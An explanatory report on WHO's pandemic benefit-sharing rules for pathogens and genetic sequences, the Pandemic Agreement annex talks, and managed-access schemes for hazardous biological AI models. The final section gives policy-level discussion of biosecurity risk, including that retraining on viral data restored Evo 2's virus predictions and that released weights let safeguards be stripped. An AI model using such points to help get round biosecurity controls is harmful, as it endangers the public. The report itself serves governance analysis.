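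GISAID's terms also don't require users to share benefits through WHO. In its 2018 draft, WHO raised the idea of a legal notice telling users they would be expected to take part in some form of monetary benefit-sharing. GISAID doubted that a notice could override existing licences, and thought every contributor might have to agree before anyone could charge for access. It also warned of damage to a decade of rapid data sharing. These are serious practical objections to changing the terms for data already in the database, but they would matter less for new sequences, whose contributors could accept different terms from the start.

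### Obligations attached to use

Indonesia and Thailand wanted sequences to carry the same obligations as viruses. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, similarly told the Assembly in 2017 that both access to sequence data and its use should trigger benefit-sharing. People's Health Movement, which supported that statement, would make access depend on accepting the Framework's obligations.

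They have a good argument from fairness, because the country that found the virus has made the same contribution whether the manufacturer works from a vial or a file. They also have a practical argument, which is that if companies can use sequences for free, a government that wants a share of the vaccine may withhold the sequence. The National Academies expect governments to fight to keep control of both pandemic strains and their sequences, given how rich countries behaved during COVID-19. Withholding sequences would deprive everyone of the fastest information about a new virus. The National Academies note that scientists quickly shared sequences instead of whole viruses when Lassa fever broke out in Nigeria in 2014, and did the same a year later for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

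A use-based rule would bind the hypothetical mRNA company only if it got the sequence from a database that applied the rule. Suppose the company agreed at login to the terms most vaccine makers have accepted, and then produced 100 million doses in a pandemic. WHO would be entitled to 10 million of them, but to none if the company had taken the same sequence from GenBank. To prevent this, every major database would have to identify its users. WHO's members have little influence over GenBank because the US government runs it, and the US left WHO in January 2026.

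IFPMA objected more broadly, arguing that a sequence is information, distinct from a physical sample, and that conditions on its use would restrict freedom of research and speech. In its draft, WHO also warned that heavy requirements could drive companies and institutions away from work on pandemic influenza. Even small delays would hinder many scientists in an outbreak, and most people who download a sequence will never sell a product. In a 2021 WHO survey cited by the National Academies, most respondents wanted sequences treated differently from physical samples, partly because people can share, alter and reshare sequences in many ways.

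This is a strong case against requiring a negotiated contract before anyone can read a sequence, but a weaker one against terms that a user accepts in a minute and that cost nothing unless the user sells a product. IFPMA's two main arguments are also hard to reconcile. If every manufacturer will need a physical virus anyway, an obligation on sequences would add little to what manufacturers already owe, and most of the extra burden would fall on researchers.

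Open publication can also partly protect the countries that supply viruses. According to Saez, WHO's staff noted that publishing a new virus's genes early may prevent anyone from patenting them as published. But they found that several publicly available sequences of pandemic viruses had already been claimed in patents. Nor does publication stop a company from patenting a vaccine it develops from the sequence.

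### Charging for what a company sells

A middle option is to leave sequences open and attach the obligation to the product. In the simplest version, any company that sold a pandemic influenza vaccine would owe a contribution, no matter how it got the virus or the sequence. Researchers could keep downloading data without registering, and WHO wouldn't have to monitor the databases.

According to the study for the Convention, working back from products would probably be less effective than recording a sequence's origin early in the research. This matters much less under the Framework than under the Convention, where payment is meant to go back to the country that supplied the resource. The Framework's members share benefits according to risk and need, so WHO wouldn't have to find out whose sequence a company had used. An influenza vaccine is also easy to identify, because its maker has to tell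 the regulator which strain it is meant to protect against.

The mRNA company could not avoid this charge by choosing a different database. But the money may be worth much less than a share of the vaccine. Suppose the company sold its 100 million doses at US$10 each and owed 1 percent of its sales. It would pay US$10 million, enough to buy a million doses at that price, whereas WHO would get 10 million doses under a typical SMTA2. The money would also arrive after the sales, when other customers might already have bought all the doses. To replace SMTA2, the rule would have to require a share of production as the vaccine left the factory.

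WHO would also need a way to impose the obligation, because a company that already has everything it needs has no reason to sign a contract. WHO can't tax companies, so governments would have to create the obligation, perhaps by making it a condition of approving or buying the vaccine. The countries with the largest manufacturers would matter most, and in the negotiations before 2011, developed countries opposed tying the transfer of viruses to binding benefit-sharing.

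The annual payment is already fairly close to this model, because it doesn't depend on receiving a virus. Governments could require every company that sells influenza products to pay it, whether or not the company uses the network. This would be fairer to the companies that pay now, but it would raise more money only if governments also raised the US$28 million total.

### The limits of a contract tied to delivery

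Tying the contract to delivery gives WHO a more convenient moment to set terms than any of the alternatives. WHO knows who is asking for the virus, has something the company wants, and can ask for a signature before handing it over. The contract also places no obligations on scientists who never receive a virus.

WHO can insist on its terms only while manufacturers have no easy substitute for the physical virus. Genetic sequences are only a partial substitute, largely because regulators ask for tests against real viruses. If regulators stopped asking for those tests, new manufacturers would lose much of their reason to sign an SMTA2, even if its text stayed the same.

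Governments would then struggle to write a new trigger. They discussed sequences from 2013 to 2019 but changed only a footnote about physical viruses, partly because companies and researchers had by then come to rely on free access to sequences. Tying the vaccine share to sales of pandemic vaccine would have been easier in 2011, when few manufacturers could have done without a physical virus and WHO still had something to offer in return.

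## Extending the system to other pathogens

The Framework covers only influenza, so when COVID-19 arrived, WHO had no claim to vaccines against it, even from companies that had promised it a share of their pandemic influenza vaccine. Governments have since tried to build a similar arrangement for other dangerous pathogens. In May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty whose Article 12 sets out the main terms of a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. They left the detailed rules to an annex, which they were still negotiating in November 2026. Until they finish it, we can't learn from the PABS system whether the influenza model works for other pathogens, though we can see from the negotiations which parts governments find hard to copy.

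### What COVID-19 added to the argument

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine from it within days. Nobody had to promise WHO any vaccine in return for the sequence. WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a joint buying scheme, but it had to compete for doses with rich governments that had ordered early.

According to Third World Network, Caribbean governments said at the July 2026 talks that countries had shared pathogens and sequences promptly, but that small island states were then last in line for vaccines, medicines and tests. They blamed their low purchasing power and said that voluntary measures would not help them.

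The same events support easy access, since a company that had to negotiate a contract first would have started work later. But a company could accept standard terms in minutes and owe vaccine only once it had made some, so the need for speed doesn't by itself justify giving access without asking for anything in return.

A contract would have solved only part of the problem, because a company can't deliver doses that its government won't let it export. India, the European Union and the United States all restricted exports of vaccines or their raw materials during the pandemic.

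### The terms agreed in 2025

During a pandemic, participating companies should aim to provide WHO with 20 percent of their real-time production, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. They would donate at least 10 percent and supply the rest at affordable prices, and would commit to this in legally binding contracts. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that the share applies to medicines and tests as well as vaccines, and that distribution would follow public health risk and need, as it does under the Framework.

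These shares are much higher than companies have accepted for influenza. By February 2023 only Seqirus had promised to donate as much as 10 percent, and no company's combined share exceeded 15 percent. If all influenza vaccine makers gave WHO 20 percent of the roughly 4.2 billion doses they could make in a pandemic, WHO would get about 840 million, about twice what it had secured by mid-2023.

WHO may end up with less than 20 percent. A SciDev.Net article, *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, describes the figure as a requirement for drug companies in participating countries, but the Lowy Institute more carefully describes it as a target for manufacturers that participate. Only the donated 10 percent is a minimum. The influenza contracts give reason for concern, because WHO mostly settled for half the combined share that the 2011 model text implied.

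Governments also want annual payments from companies, but they still have to settle who would pay, how much and for what. They can't simply reuse the influenza formula, which depends on the running costs of an existing network. For other pathogens, governments would first have to decide which laboratories to count and which companies depend on them.

| | Influenza Framework | Pandemic Agreement |
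|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Assembly resolution, in use since 2011 | Treaty, not yet open for signature |
| Pathogens | Influenza viruses with pandemic potential, except seasonal ones | Pathogens with pandemic potential; no agreed list yet |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the definition of covered materials | Covered, but terms of access disputed |
| WHO's share of real-time production | Usually 10% of vaccine in total | Target of 20% of vaccines, medicines and tests |
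| Donated part | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Contracts | More than 100 signed | Binding contracts planned; text not agreed |
| Annual payments | US$28 million in total | Amount and payers not settled |
| Laboratories | Long-established influenza network | WHO-coordinated network still under discussion |

The new system will also take longer to start. The World Health Assembly must adopt the annex before countries can sign and ratify the Agreement, which enters into force after 60 ratifications, according to PAHO's *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), from the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls this sequence uncommon in international law. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and will not be bound, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. American companies could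 still sign contracts with WHO, but without any commitment from their government under the Agreement.

### Should companies sign before they get a pathogen?

Most developing countries want the Framework's basic rule, under which a recipient accepts its obligations before it gets the material. In December 2025, more than 80 of them, from the Africa Group and the cross-regional Group for Equity, presented draft standard contracts. Together these countries have three-quarters of the world's population. Indonesia, whose refusal to share viruses led to the Framework, often speaks for the Group for Equity.

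The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised this as a "transactional approach". *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports Indonesia's reply in September that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, refused to accept voluntary contributions or goodwill in place of the link between access and benefits. Several blocs also cited Article 12, which calls for terms that "provide legal certainty".

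The EU's alternative is a "hybrid" model, which Spain presented in July. It starts from the premise that the PABS system is "non-exclusive", because countries already share pathogens and data through several channels and will go on doing so. In Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, the model is described as having legally binding obligations throughout, though they vary with the type of user and the severity of the emergency. Third World Network, which strongly opposes the model, gives more detail. A country sending a pathogen to the laboratory network could choose one of three routes:

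- green: the recipient signs a shipping agreement that contains no duty to share benefits
- orange: the recipient also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later
- red: the recipient signs that contract before it gets the pathogen

The red route matches the Framework's written rule for pandemic influenza viruses. The orange route resembles what WHO seems to do in practice and would have the same weakness, because a company that already has the virus has little reason to sign quickly. Third World Network adds that the EU proposal sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. The green route would leave benefit-sharing to incentives.

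Alexandra Finch, of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, argues that the hybrid approach best matches how scientists already share data, and thinks it could bring in a wider pool of benefits. Her support depends on conditions, including enforceable benefit-sharing duties and permanent identifiers for tracing how people use the data. With those conditions, the approach would be much closer to what developing countries want. Without them, companies would obviously prefer green, and if a country insisted on red, they might get a similar pathogen from a less demanding supplier.

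The blocs are less united than their statements suggest. Ravelo (2024) reported in *Are pandemic treaty negotiations dividing the Africa group?* that a few African countries had supported the EU's text on access and benefit-sharing during earlier talks.

### Registration or anonymous access

The Framework's negotiators did not settle how it would treat genetic sequences in 2011. Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement covers them, so governments have to decide what a person must do before downloading a sequence.

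The EU model would recognise two kinds of database. Some would require users to register and accept a data access agreement, while others would let them click to accept terms without giving their names. Developing countries oppose the second kind because WHO would have to work out who had used a sequence and then pursue them for benefits, and users could easily deny having downloaded it. The objection is sound, since WHO could hardly use the terms to collect vaccine from someone it cannot identify.

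Databases can require users to register without ending open science. Third World Network notes that Germany has repeatedly described GISAID, which requires registration, as an open-access database. Managers of Pathoplexus, a newer database that lets scientists choose between open release and temporary restrictions, reportedly told negotiators that registration would not necessarily conflict with their values.

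The Africa Group proposes much more than registration. In its "federated" model, each country keeps its sequences in a database of its choice, ideally a national one. A researcher registers once with a central WHO hub, accepts the terms and receives a single credential. The hub sends each request to the database that holds the sequence, the analysis runs there, and only the results leave. Users can't download raw sequences unless the country that supplied them agrees. A manufacturer must also sign a contract with WHO to donate 10 percent of its products and provide another 10 percent at cost.

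An African negotiator told Third World Network that the current research system favours countries with strong laboratories and computing. Under the federated model, countries would need to build more of that capacity at home and would keep control of their data. The EU and others worry that the model would slow access to information about a new pathogen. Its supporters answer that a similar European system for genomic data works across 22 countries and returns results in about 5 to 30 minutes.

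Half an hour is short compared with the time it takes to make a vaccine. But scientists tracking an outbreak may run many analyses a day, each comparing new sequences with older ones, and every country's database would have to stay available even during that country's own emergency. The larger difficulty is that a vaccine maker eventually needs the actual sequence of the gene it will use. Once the hub releases that sequence, the company can copy it, so the hub can no longer control the data once manufacturing begins. The contract would still bind the company, but not anyone else who obtained a copy.

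Sequences may also reach public databases by other routes. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan acknowledged the view that manufacturers could get sequences anyway, but replied that "availability somewhere" is different from lawful and traceable access. Pakistan added that countries will share with more confidence when they can see what they get in return. This explains well why governments might share, but it gives a company no reason to avoid the free copy in a public database.

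### Attaching the duty to sales

Knowledge Ecology International would avoid this problem by separating the main duty to share vaccine from access to pathogens and data. Governments would require any manufacturer seeking to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it had a binding agreement with WHO, regardless of where it got the pathogen or sequence.

Suppose a company makes 500 million doses of vaccine against a new coronavirus. Under the African model, WHO would get 50 million doses free and another 50 million at cost, but only if the company had obtained the pathogen or its sequence through the system. Under the EU model's green route, WHO would be entitled to none. Knowledge Ecology International's rule would require the company to have an agreement before it could sell the vaccine in a participating country. If it met the Agreement's 20 percent target, WHO would get 100 million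 doses.

The sales rule holds up best against copying, but governments would have to enforce it during a pandemic, when a health minister would be unlikely to keep an effective vaccine off the market just because its maker hadn't signed with WHO. The rule would therefore work best on companies that already sell other products and could sign in advance. A new company whose first product was the pandemic vaccine would be in a much stronger bargaining position.

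### Outbreaks that never become pandemics

Many dangerous outbreaks stay regional. WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern, a formal alert it has used for Ebola, even if the disease never becomes a pandemic. If companies owed vaccine only during a pandemic, a country that shared an Ebola virus might receive nothing.

Extending the system to other pathogens was one of the main disputes in September. According to Third World Network, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency but would not commit to providing health products during one. A delegate from a developing country answered that countries could not accept a duty to share at the early stages unless they also received benefits then. Other governments, rich and poor, suggested a narrow list of pathogens, at least to begin with.

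The delegate's position seems a fair bargain and makes practical sense, because delivering vaccine early may keep an outbreak from spreading. But a small outbreak creates only a small market, and a percentage of real-time production is worth little if no company is producing anything. WHO might need promises of stockpiled doses or research help instead.

Governments also disagree about when the duty to share should begin. Many, especially in developed countries, want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU fears that a government might keep quiet about a dangerous pathogen because it posed no active risk. Opponents answer that a risk assessment should come first, because scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population when it threatens nobody. Delegates broadly agreed on the sequence of assessment, notification and sharing,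 with permanent identifiers on both materials and sequences, but not on whether any of it would be a legal obligation.

### Licences and later products

Technology transfer was the last dispute in the 2025 negotiations. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), some countries wanted a strictly voluntary approach and others wanted stronger obligations. The Lowy Institute attributes the resulting discretionary wording to high-income countries' wish to protect their industries' technology. Governments kept their existing freedom under world trade rules to use compulsory measures when voluntary talks fail.

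The influenza contracts suggest that voluntary wording won't produce much, since no vaccine maker had chosen SMTA2's licensing options by February 2023.

The Africa Group has since raised a related problem. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the group wants rules for intellectual property and for products developed from shared sequences, so that companies can't use later innovation to escape the duty to share benefits. For example, a company might heavily alter a viral gene before putting it in a vaccine, then argue that the result no longer counted as the shared sequence. An obligation based on what the vaccine protects against would leave less room for that argument.

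### Which laboratories, and what about influenza?

Both the African and European models would move physical samples through a WHO-coordinated laboratory network. Governments have probably found this part of the Framework easiest to accept, but they have not settled which laboratories would belong or what those laboratories could do outside the system. In the African model, a laboratory would accept a standard transfer agreement before any shipment. A design by WHO staff would let network laboratories send pathogens to recipients outside the PABS system under a shipping agreement and leave benefits to be negotiated later. It attracted little interest, and delegates from both developed and developing countries complained that it misrepresented their proposals.

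The Africa Group also wants money and technical support for national laboratories. The request is reasonable because a government can hardly identify a pathogen within a day if it lacks the staff or equipment.

Negotiators have not yet settled whether the annex will cover influenza. Until September, a note in the draft listed the exclusion of influenza viruses among the matters for further consultation. Negotiators removed the note that month while rewriting the definition, which now combines a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. They had not yet discussed the provisions for the list or the criteria, so the deletion doesn't mean they decided to include influenza.

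Keeping influenza separate would protect a system that already has signed contracts and regular payments. It would also leave companies with lighter obligations for influenza than for other pathogens, and would not close the Framework's gap over sequences. If governments brought influenza into the new system, they would have to say whether the 20 percent target replaced a company's existing promise or was added to it. Seqirus has promised 12.5 percent, so adding the target would bring its total to 32.5 percent.

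### From May 2026 to May 2027

Governments were supposed to finish the annex by the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In March they agreed to an extra round of talks from 27 April to 1 May (WHO, 2026), but those also ended without agreement. According to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*, all member states supported continuing the talks.

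At the end of the July meeting, delegates took the competing models home to study. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, said then that many members thought they could finish in 2026. In September, delegates worked on the definition of covered pathogens, the steps after a country detects one, and the make-up of an advisory group. They held informal talks in October. When the next formal meeting opened on 2 November, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, asked delegates to discuss its federated model and warned against a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

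On 13 November, governments reaffirmed that they would finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports further sessions in January, February and March, and "significant progress" on access and on sharing benefits within a legally binding system. That might mean the two sides had moved closer on contracts, but the article mentions no agreement on standard terms or anonymous databases. WHO's officials and negotiators had also reported progress in May and July, so the wording is weak evidence that a deal is near.

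### What influenza made easier

The missed deadline doesn't by itself show that the model fails outside influenza. The influenza negotiators took almost four years to agree, and they argued over much the same question of whether access should carry binding obligations. That conflict would probably arise over any pathogen whose vaccine was scarce.

Other pressures come from outside the talks. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reported in November 2025 that the United States was negotiating deals to give several African countries aid against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in exchange for information on pathogens. African governments wanted sharing to go only through WHO's system, but some would struggle to refuse the aid. Such deals would give American users another route to the pathogens and weaken the bloc's bargaining position. Indonesia's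 deal with Baxter showed that private arrangements can compete with a common system for influenza too, so this problem is also mostly political.

Extending the system to other pathogens raises two problems that influenza negotiators didn't have to solve, the lack of a laboratory network and the lack of regular customers. They already had a long-established network, and companies that needed its advice every year to make seasonal vaccine. For a virus that causes an outbreak once a decade, there may be no company with a continuing reason to pay for laboratories or stay on good terms with WHO. Governments also have to write one set of rules for pathogens that spread in different ways, need different containment and may have no vaccine.

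The Cali Fund, under the Convention on Biological Diversity, offers some evidence of how much those regular customers matter. The Convention's parties set it up in 2024 to collect a percentage of profit or 0.1% of turnover from companies that use genetic sequences. Kreiken, in *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)*, reports that a few start-ups have paid but that large companies' participation has not got under way. Payments to the fund are voluntary. The influenza payments arguably are too, yet influenza companies have eventually paid nearly all of what WHO asked for.

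Dependence on the influenza network probably explains part of that difference, but the amount owed matters too. A company with US$10 billion in turnover would owe the Cali Fund US$10 million, more than a third of what the whole influenza industry pays WHO in a year. Kreiken also mentions complaints that the rates are out of proportion to some sectors' use of sequences, and companies waiting for legal certainty.

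Coronaviruses may be the closest match to influenza, because companies still sell COVID-19 vaccines and update them as the virus changes. WHO could approach these manufacturers before the next emergency, and they would have a continuing use for new samples and sequences. WHO would have much less to offer manufacturers for a virus that nobody yet makes a vaccine against.

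## How access to hazardous biological AI models is controlled in 2026

Some developers and funders of biological AI models now favour managed access, which means giving only verified users access to a model or dataset, with stricter conditions as the risk rises. OpenAI already runs such a scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model. Three other schemes are mainly proposals or plans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, has published a framework that developers could adopt. A group of researchers has proposed controls on training data. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning access rules for an AI platform it has only started to build.

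### What makes a model hazardous

Carter and Butchello (2026) warn in NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a model that predicts how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, could help someone design either a vaccine or a more harmful variant. They list three features that raise the risk: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many organisms. The danger also depends on whether a malicious person could turn a design into a real pathogen, which takes materials and laboratory work that software doesn't supply.

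*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the evidence, which comes from models whose developers left out virus data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests without viral proteins in its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals and plants), and it then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

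These were all computer tests. They show that a model learns more about viruses when its developers train it on viral data, but they don't show that it can design a more dangerous virus that works. Bloomfield and colleagues call the evidence early. They also assume that the most hazardous data are experimental results linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, although they acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

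General-purpose models also complicate access control, because they can do biological work without being trained mainly on biological data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. GPT-Rosalind is now a general-purpose model too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and OpenAI gave it no extra training. The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them.

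OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of the questions and answered 78.3 percent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and answered 63.3 percent correctly. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that refusals might hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85 percent on this measure, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "high" biological capability, one level below its top category. OpenAI cautions that such tests don't fully measure a model's ability to cause harm. A malicious user with access to a high-scoring model might still fail in the laboratory.

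### Data, weights and hosted use

Controls on training data take effect earliest, since nobody can train a model on data they can't get. But if one developer leaves out data that remain public, someone else can add them through further training, as happened with Evo 2. Carter and Butchello write that a skilled user who has a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Withholding the weights while publishing everything else therefore protects a model only if most people can't afford to train it.

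Weights give the fullest access, because anyone who has them and the code can remove built-in safeguards and pass the model on without oversight. The developer can't take back the weights after publishing them.

With hosted access, users send requests to a computer that the provider controls and get back only the results. The provider can watch for unusual requests, refuse some of them and cut off a user, although it can't take back answers it has already given. Hosting can also help people who couldn't otherwise run the model, because they don't need powerful computers or much technical expertise. Some services let users adapt a model with their own data without giving them the weights.

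Models with openly downloadable weights, such as Evo 2, are already beyond most of these controls. EvolutionaryScale has openly released a smaller version of ESM3 for academic research. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and lets academic and other non-commercial users download the weights.

These examples don't show how many capable models people can already download. Carter and Butchello draw on a 2025 risk index of biological AI tools by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, but neither they nor Bloomfield and colleagues give a count. A useful count would also have to separate hazardous models from harmless ones. Carter and Butchello, for example, see no reason to restrict a model that only predicts whether proteins will interact.

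### OpenAI's scheme for GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for selected American business customers. It extended access to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Customers use the model on a hosted service and don't receive the weights.

OpenAI decides who qualifies. An organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved staff. During the preview period, OpenAI also asked for a named person responsible for safety and a government ID check (*Request access*). Government bodies apply through a separate route, which Infobae describes as limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

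OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model. Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-Rosalind-6, though only for a limited set of approved organisations. Discovery customers need a further review to move to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly even though Research has the more capable model, probably because it has checked Research customers more thoroughly.

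Before OpenAI activates access, a verified owner or administrator must accept its terms on the organisation's behalf. Only authorised staff may use the model, and only for internal work. They may not share their credentials or offer the model to outsiders through a product. According to Infobae, customers must also have a qualified person review the output before it informs an experiment, a publication or another important decision. OpenAI would find it hard to check this review because it happens inside the customer's organisation.

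OpenAI's help page doesn't list penalties for breaking these rules, but its terms for a related programme covering its mainline models do. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI may suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and must cover third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms. These terms may not apply to GPT-Rosalind, but OpenAI would have little reason to be more lenient with a model that answers more hazardous questions.

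The scheme depends heavily on choosing the right customers. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and described vetted access as the "primary safeguard" in that model's system card. GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses more knowledge-test questions than its predecessor, which refused only 1.8 percent, but far fewer than Astra. An approved scientist who turned malicious would therefore be refused less often than a member of the public, and OpenAI would have to rely on monitoring and on the scientist's employer.

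OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for version 5.5. OpenAI was restricting access voluntarily when the first version came out in April, according to a TIME article summarised in Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*. In that article, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected to companies making such decisions, comparing it to letting them decide how much pollution to put in drinking water. OpenAI replied that vetting gets more capable systems to verified users sooner. That supports having a vetting scheme but doesn't address Leahy's objection to companies running it. A company that restricts access voluntarily can also relax the restrictions when a competitor offers easier terms.

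### NTI's framework for developers

Carter and Butchello leave access decisions to each model's developer or to a platform that hosts models for developers. The developer first assigns the model to one of four risk levels, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. The conditions for access depend on the risk level and on whether the user wants to download the model or use a hosted version.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
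|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

One example given for level 3 is a model that redesigns a virus widely used in gene therapy so that patients' existing immunity doesn't block it. To use a hosted version, a hospital researcher would confirm her email address and show that she belonged to a relevant institution. To download the weights, she would also have to prove her identity, perhaps on a video call, show some link to the scientific community and explain why she needed the model. At level 4, the developer would check funding documents or ask a colleague about the project.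 Even these checks are lighter than those of companies that make DNA to order, which often want a biosafety officer's signature before filling their riskiest orders.

The user would accept a licence that allows sharing only with other legitimate users at level 2 and forbids sharing at levels 3 and 4. For those higher levels, Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature or keeping the weights on a protected system that prevents downloading.

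A host could monitor how many requests each person makes and screen them for signs of danger, such as a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. It could then question the user or refuse to produce the output. A few of the experts the authors consulted suggested involving law enforcement where warranted. The framework gives developers far fewer options for downloaded models. They could perhaps sue someone who broke the licence, but they would first have to discover the breach, and they couldn't recover the copies.

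This guidance is voluntary. Carter and Butchello based it on interviews and a workshop, and they acknowledge that the field has no established way to assign risk levels. Two developers could therefore put similar models at different levels, and a user turned away by one could go to the other. It is also difficult to restrict access after a model's weights have been released. Evo 2 resembles Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 model, a general model trained on diverse genomes. Only identifiable users should get the weights of a level 2 model, but Evo 2's are already openly available.

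### Five levels for training data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict hazardous data before AI developers can get them. Their proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels and covers only newly created data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

| Level | Type of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
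| 0 | All biological data not listed below | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access and audit logs |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, from virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity and hardware security keys |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, from virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, and a secure research environment |
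| 4 | Data on variants more transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening, and a secure research environment |

At the two highest levels, scientists would bring their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. They couldn't take out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient records, although not for large-scale AI training.

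The authors propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify a project's data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

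To get into a secure environment, researchers and their institutions would sign an agreement to use the data only for approved projects in the public interest. Providers would log who used the data and look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download shortly before someone leaves a job. Hidden markers in the data might help trace a leak, but they are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. The proposal doesn't specify penalties for a breach.

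The proposal would leave existing data open, so it would do little about models that developers can train on that data. It would matter more if the most useful experimental results were still to come, as the proposal predicts. It acknowledges that the levels would have to be revised if models could learn enough from sequences alone.

The lowest restricted level is so broad that, taken literally, it covers new influenza virus sequences, which laboratories now publish for vaccine makers and everyone else. The proposal would lift restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but scientists often need to compare sequences before they know an outbreak is serious.

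### CEPI's planned platform

CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to combine data and AI tools for every stage of vaccine development, from tracking a new pathogen to preparing an application to regulators. Its technical development is "just beginning", according to Carter and Olsen in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, so its access rules are still plans.

Researchers, public health officials, vaccine manufacturers and others around the world could apply for access, and CEPI would check them more strictly for riskier tools or data. Users who needed the full platform would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners that would also protect patient records, company secrets and data that countries had shared under international agreements. CEPI is also considering an AI agent that would monitor the system and flag possible risks.

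CEPI hasn't settled who would make the access decisions. At a workshop CEPI held with WHO's African office in Nairobi in March 2026, participants wanted a representative, transparent body that users trust. Carter and Olsen don't say what would happen to a user who broke the rules, although CEPI could presumably cut off access to anything it hosts.

The plan resembles NTI's framework partly because Sarah Carter co-wrote both, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supported both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a wider consensus than it might appear.

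### Fairness to researchers in poorer countries

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at well-known institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed were concerned that newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South, would find it harder to qualify. A scientist doing legitimate work at a small laboratory may have few publications and no institutional email address.

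Carter and Butchello say that developers should use flexible criteria and accept a reasonable explanation when an applicant lacks the usual evidence. One interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge each application, and another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello also argue that hosted access can be fairer than open weights, because a free download is of little use to someone without the computers to run it.

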